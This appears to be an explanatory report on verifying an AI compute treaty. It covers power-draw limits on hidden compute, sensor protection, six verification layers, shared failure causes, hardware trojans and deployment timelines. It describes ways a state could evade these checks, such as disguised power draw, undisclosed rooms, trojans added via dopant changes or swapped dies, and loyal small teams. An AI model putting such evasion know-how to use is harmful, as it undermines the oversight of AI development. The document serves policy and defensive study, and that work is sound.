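Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much uncertainty this causes on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The hidden operations that used the least energy took about 0.51 picojoules each. If the verifier has to allow for 2.19 picojoules per declared operation and the prover uses only 1.10, the spare energy is enough for two hidden operations per declared one. The chip may not have time for that many, so the final estimate is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit.

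The table shows the most hidden work a verifier would have to allow for, as a percentage of the declared-format operations the chip could do at full speed over the whole period. Each row adds to the knowledge or assumptions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Possible hidden work |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work takes, from running it again under known conditions | 34% |
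| Hidden work takes at least as much energy as two AI workloads measured in the laboratory | 7.1% |
| The chip never falls to its lowest idle power | 5.9% |

The top figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a number format that the chip handles faster. It is a cautious upper limit that real programs may never reach. But in one experiment, a dishonest run used the same total energy as an honest one while doing hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much a chip computed.

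Running the declared work again helps only if the verifier also knows the prover's clock speed, which is closely tied to voltage. Without knowing the clock speed, the limit stays at about 100%, and Kimpson and colleagues say there is no deployable way to check it yet. They suggest an antenna beside the rack might be able to measure it. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the prover would do, so they would be hard to defend in a treaty dispute.

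The limits also come from one type of GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues took the energy figures from the chips' own counters. An outside meter would also measure power lost in conversion and used for cooling, which would add uncertainty.

### What a 5% error could hide

Suppose a verifier could account for all but 5% of the computing on 10,000 H100s. The remainder is equivalent to 500 chips. The usual server version of the H100 has a rated peak of about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. (NVIDIA also advertises a figure twice as high, but it applies only to matrices with a special pattern of zeros.) If the hidden work reached 40% of the peak for 90 days, the total would be

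500 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations

At this rate, a secret run would take about 19 months to pass 10²⁵ operations. A 5% error might be tolerable under a treaty with that limit if inspectors had other chances to find the run during those months. With the same error on 100,000 chips, the prover could pass the limit in less than two months.

The 500 chips at 40% of their peak would use only 2% of the cluster's full capacity. The best result for the A100 was 5.9%, nearly three times as much. If that result also held for the H100 cluster, which nobody has shown, the prover could hide about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. With the 34% limit, it could hide about 2.6 × 10²⁵, so a single 90-day run could pass the threshold.

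Measuring for longer wouldn't reduce this uncertainty. Random meter errors average out over time, but a prover can keep the power use of its declared work low for as long as it likes.

The verifier gains more from knowing that the chips were busy. If declared work fills 95% of a chip's capacity, hidden work in the remaining time is limited to 10%, even in a format that runs twice as fast. But large training runs often use only about 40% of peak capacity, and the 116% limit for the A100 occurs at almost exactly that level. To rule out hidden work in the remaining time, a verifier would need to know whether an honest run could have gone faster. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, along with predicting how much power a declared workload should use.

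### Protecting the sensor

The prover controls both the chips and the room around the sensor, so the verifier would have to supply the sensor, seal it in a tamper-evident enclosure and protect the connection that carries its readings. The verifier would also need to know that the chips draw no power that the sensor doesn't measure. Kimpson's probe, for example, measured the current in the GPU's main power cable but not the current the GPU draws through its slot in the server.

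Recognising training and accounting for compute may require different sensors. The probes that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used respond only to changes in current, so they can help recognise training but can't measure total energy. Compute accounting needs a separate power meter.

The amount of data would be a problem too. At Kimpson's rate of about 200,000 measurements per second per GPU, and two bytes per measurement, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 345 terabytes a day. Computers beside the sensors would have to do some of the analysis, and the verifier would have to protect those computers too. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need staff on site continuously.

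The prover also has reason to worry about the sensor, because a detailed recording of the current might reveal secrets. Researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Slower sampling should reveal less and would still be enough to recognise training in most of the tests. The analysis could also run inside a sealed device that sends out only alarms, if both sides can inspect its design.

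No published test has used a cluster as large as those a treaty would cover. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight together. All tested only NVIDIA hardware. A real data centre would also run many models at once and keep adding new ones, and the verifier would need to recognise each one.

The other large unknown is how well detection would work against stronger disguises. Kimpson did not adapt the hidden runs to evade the detector, and the recordings didn't include the disguise that had worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's method. Rahman and Tajdari let an attacker study their classifier, but the attacker used only standard AI software. A state could write its own low-level programs for the chip, which would give it much finer control over the current the chip draws.

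## Whether several checks together are safer than one

Baker and colleagues base their RAND paper on the idea that a verifier can accept checks that someone could break, as long as cheating means breaking several of them and they would fail for different reasons. For example, a state that learns to disguise its chips' power draw may still have to evade a network tap, pass a re-run of its declared work and keep several hundred employees from talking.

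### The six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did the declared work run as described? Does it follow the treaty's rules? Did the known data centres do any other large-scale work? Does the prover have undeclared data centres? They define a layer as a set of related checks that together answer all four questions. One layer could verify a treaty on its own, and the others would be backups.

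| Layer | Source of evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records from the AI chips | Copied keys or flawed chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encryption, or links without taps |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, plus re-execution of declared work | Disguised work and wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation | A small, loyal team |
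| Interviews | Staff who give a violation away by accident | A team that lies well |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Good counter-intelligence |

One check can back up another only if both can catch the same kind of cheating. Suppose a verifier has three checks, each with an 80% chance of catching what it looks for. If all three look for the same secret run, they will very probably find it. But if one re-runs declared work, another looks for spare capacity in known buildings and the third looks for hidden buildings, the prover can cheat in a way that only one of them could catch, and it has a 20% chance of getting away with it.

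Hidden data centres are the hardest case for the technical layers, because taps and meters in known buildings can't find them. Baker and colleagues propose tracing a random sample of AI chips from manufacture to destruction. They treat satellite images, financial audits and suppliers' records as useful extras, since a careful state could get around each one.

They also argue that the layers protect one another, because defeating a technical check requires people who could talk. An interviewee who had worked in chip manufacturing told them that changing an existing chip's design normally needs several approvals, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many people in the company. A prover could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies have done this, and their employees could talk too.

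### What employees could reveal

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Whistleblower programmes already work in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported paying whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its rewards are 10 to 30% of the fines a tip contributes to, which implies fines of at least $2 billion.

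Under a treaty, the prover might be watching its employees' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the relevant staff regularly visit an office that the verifier secures, near their workplace. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so the prover can't tell who reported something. During the visit, each employee reads the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. An engineer who had worked on an undeclared training run would notice that it was missing. The verifier takes away only a hash of the declarations, which it uses to confirm that they match the ones it received.

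The prover could leave people out or send impostors. The verifier could search publications for names the prover left out and test whether visitors know what someone in their job should know. It could discourage false accusations by paying rewards only for claims it confirms independently.

Interviews can also catch people who don't want to report anything, because colleagues who lie may contradict each other. Both sides would agree on a narrow list of topics beforehand to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

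National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the prover's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. A small country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But other countries may find it hard to check an agency's claims, especially if the agency won't reveal its sources.

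All three personnel layers depend on how many people know about the violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it is 95%. If ten people know, it is under 10%, and a state would choose those ten for their loyalty. The precedents from finance may also be too encouraging, because the government protects a whistleblower who reports a bank but may be the one accused when someone reports a treaty violation.

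Fewer people may also need to know about a violation as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect people would still lead the organisations and build and maintain the data centres. They suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove this behaviour, but whoever removed it would also know about the violation and might reveal it.

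### What a shared weakness costs

Suppose three checks each miss a violation 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all three at once. The chance of missing the violation becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

That is about seven times as high. Adding or improving checks hardly helps, because the 5% remains:

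| Checks | Chance that all miss the violation |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.8% |
| Three, with a 5% shared cause | 5.8% |
| Six, with a 5% shared cause | 5.0% |
| Three better ones that each miss 10%, with a 5% shared cause | 5.1% |
| Three, with a 1% shared cause | 1.8% |
| Two, fully independent | 4.0% |

The 5% figure is an example, but the pattern holds for other numbers. Two checks with no shared weakness can be safer than three that share one.

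Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". At least four causes could make several of them fail together:

- **The same chip supplier.** A hidden flaw in the prover's chips could falsify their signed records. If the checking cluster uses the same chips, the flaw could also falsify the re-runs and the power patterns that the verifier uses for comparison.
- **The same site access.** Taps, meters, cameras and seals all sit in the prover's building. A room that inspectors don't know about, with its own power and data cables, would escape all of them. IAEA inspectors check nuclear facilities for hidden rooms and pipes during construction, and inspectors could check new data centres in the same way.
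- **The same software.** The chips' logs, the tapped data and the declared work could all go to one trusted cluster for analysis. Using one cluster saves money, but an error in its software could then spoil three layers.
- **The same colluding staff.** A team that keeps quiet and lies well defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If it includes the technicians who look after the sensors, it threatens the technical layers too.

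A government can also create several of these causes at once. Baker and colleagues are concerned with cases where the chip designer, factory, cloud provider and AI company may all be working together on the state's orders.

Some layers of verification interfere with each other. Confidential computing encrypts the traffic that a network tap needs to read. To avoid this conflict, the prover could share the decryption keys with chips under its own supervision, or use confidential computing only for occasional tests on a few chips. Better security around AI models would also make it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to break in and look for violations.

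A technical check and a human one have the least in common, so a verifier limited to two checks should probably choose one of each.

### Hidden circuits

The checking hardware is the most worrying shared cause of failure, because every technical layer needs a chip to sign, record or analyse evidence. A designer or factory could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware trojan, that does nothing during tests. When the circuit receives a certain signal, it might leak a secret key or report a match where there is none.

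Ilhan and colleagues surveyed ways to prevent this in April 2026, covering every stage from design to manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues pick out three kinds of attack from the survey. An attacker could hide a trojan in a ready-made circuit block that the chip's designer buys from another company. A factory could change the impurities in the silicon that control how transistors behave, without changing the wiring. Someone could also swap the piece of silicon inside a finished package for another. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single technique is enough. This is also a reason to combine several, so the problem of shared weaknesses comes up again inside the chip.

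The most direct way to look for a trojan is to take a chip apart:

1. Inspectors choose chips at random, remove their layers one at a time and scan each layer with an electron microscope.
2. They compare the scans with the layout that the designer gave them.
3. They check that this layout matches the circuit's description in code.
4. They search that description for back doors.

Chip companies already use methods like these to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. But matching a scanned layout to its code is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Verifiers also need to search the design for back doors because they may not trust the designer. Much hardware security research assumes that the designer is honest and the factory is dishonest, so it is of limited use when a rival state's own company designed the chip.

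A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so taking one apart is slow. To save time, inspectors could take 100 copies and strip each down to a different layer. At $30,000 for an H100, the copies would cost $3 million. This method could find a circuit that is in every copy, but it might miss one that the factory added to only a few. If 1% of the chips had a trojan, inspectors would have to take apart 299 chips, by the earlier inspection formula, for a 95% chance of including one with the trojan. Those chips would cost about $9 million, not counting the laboratory. Inspectors could cut the work by scanning only the part of the chip that handles security, or by relying on small monitoring devices with much simpler chips.

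A dishonest designer might be able to cheat without a trojan by understating the chip's top speed, which would leave the prover spare time for secret work. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or working out the true speed from the scans.

### Avoiding the need for a trusted chip

A verifier can rely less on any one supplier by running the same calculation on devices from different companies. If the answers differ, at least one device is wrong. Trojans would escape notice only if they made both devices give the same false answer at the same time. This check works best for calculations that give exactly the same result on any chip, which Gensyn's software has made possible for small models.

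But chips from two brands could contain the same trojan if one factory makes both, or if both designers bought the same circuit block. Ilhan and colleagues cite the concentration of the chip supply chain as one reason hardware is hard to verify. Petrie's security blocks have a similar limit, since the thousands of blocks on one chip all come from a single factory.

Some of the prover's work may run only on the prover's type of chip. The prover could convert the code for the verifier's hardware, or the verifier could simulate the prover's chip in software. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that simulation would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would suit only very small samples.

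For devices that monitor each AI chip, the verifier has to choose between protection and independence. Petrie and Aarne explain that building the guarantee processor into the AI chip makes it harder to separate the two, or to divert chips from the factory before the processor is added. But a built-in processor is harder for outsiders to audit. A separate device could come from another supplier and be added to existing chips, but an attacker could remove it more easily.

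Cankaya and colleagues' secure gateway avoids the problem of a shared chip supplier, because each side watches the other's processor instead of trusting it. A trojan in one side's processor therefore shouldn't be able to deceive the other side. But the gateway still depends on control of the site.

### The price of more checks

Every added layer gives the verifier another way to learn secrets. A network tap built by a rival could copy a model or shut down a cluster. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design. The prover would scan the devices, take some apart, and limit how much data they can send. A few kilobytes could reveal part of an algorithm, while a yes-or-no verdict reveals almost nothing. They also warn that verification could slow innovation and concentrate power. Partly for this reason, they would apply it only to work that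 uses thousands of chips for months.

Making the equipment would also be a large industrial project. If every AI chip had its own sensor or tap, the verifier would need millions of these devices. NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag an honest prover 1% of the time, at least one will do so about 3% of the time. The verifier could require two of the three to raise an alarm, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.03%. But if each check misses 20% of violations, this rule would miss about 10% of them, compared with 0.8% when a single alarm is enough. A better approach is to investigate every alarm and accuse the prover only when a different kind of evidence supports the alarm.

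### Ambiguous and conflicting findings

Baker and colleagues list five responses to unclear evidence, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Ask the prover to explain. Arms-control experts have recommended permanent commissions for this purpose.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or team more closely, with more samples and interviews. The IAEA often responds to unclear findings by counting a facility's nuclear material again, which is slow and expensive.
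3. Use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. The tests could report more than a yes or no, for example, or inspectors could read some of the prover's code.
4. Demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation.
5. Apply part of a penalty, so that a state can't break the treaty through many small violations that are each hard to prove.

Switching off clusters stops a secret run only if the run is on a known cluster, and it could cost an honest prover a lot of money. It makes sense only when the suspected harm is serious and imminent.

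Conflicting evidence is harder to handle. Suppose a whistleblower reports a secret training run, and the verifier gives the report a 50% chance of being true. Three technical checks then find nothing. If honest provers always pass these checks and the checks are independent, the chance of a secret run falls to about 0.8%. If there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all three checks miss the run, it falls only to about 5.4%, which may still justify an investigation.

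What the whistleblower says also matters. If the whistleblower reports that the chips contain a trojan, clean results from those chips are almost worthless, because a working trojan would produce them too. The verifier would learn more by taking some of the chips apart or interviewing people at the factory.

### Which layers could be ready first

The personnel layers need the least preparation. Intelligence agencies already operate, and whistleblower programmes and interviews need offices, rules and legal protections rather than new technology. Baker and colleagues think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

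Ansari reached a similar result after rating 20 hardware-level mechanisms. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring are usable now, but the mechanisms a treaty would need most are among the least developed. These are on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, and enforcement built into chips.

| Method | What could start soon | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Regular visits and agreed questions | Protection from the employee's own government |
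| National intelligence | Already in use | Evidence that other countries can check |
| Power measurement | Metering of whole data centres | Precise compute accounting |
| Re-execution | Small trials | Jointly secured clusters and tests for forged records |
| Network taps | A demonstration at the data centre's boundary | Taps on the fastest links between chips |
| On-chip features | Trials with existing confidential computing | Hardware that can resist its owner |

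New chips take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner.

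An early treaty would therefore rely mostly on people, simple power meters and some re-execution. It would depend heavily on the three personnel layers, even though they all fail if only a few loyal people know about the violation.

Small trials have begun. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run safety tests using confidential computing. Such a pilot can show whether a company and a government can test a model without exposing their secrets, but because the participants were cooperating, it gives little evidence about a state that wants to cheat. Funding has also been modest. Research on flexHEG received $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 to 10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

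In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues called for a physical demonstration of their gateway. The demonstration might need only one AI server, the gateway and a second server for checking. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots, then recruiting the best available attackers, perhaps through an international contest or from intelligence agencies, before mass production begins.

These attackers should test the checks together as well as one at a time. In the earlier example, the 5% shared cause would raise each check's miss rate only from 20% to 24%, which separate tests could easily overlook. A single team trying to get one secret run past every check would be much more likely to find the weakness the checks share.
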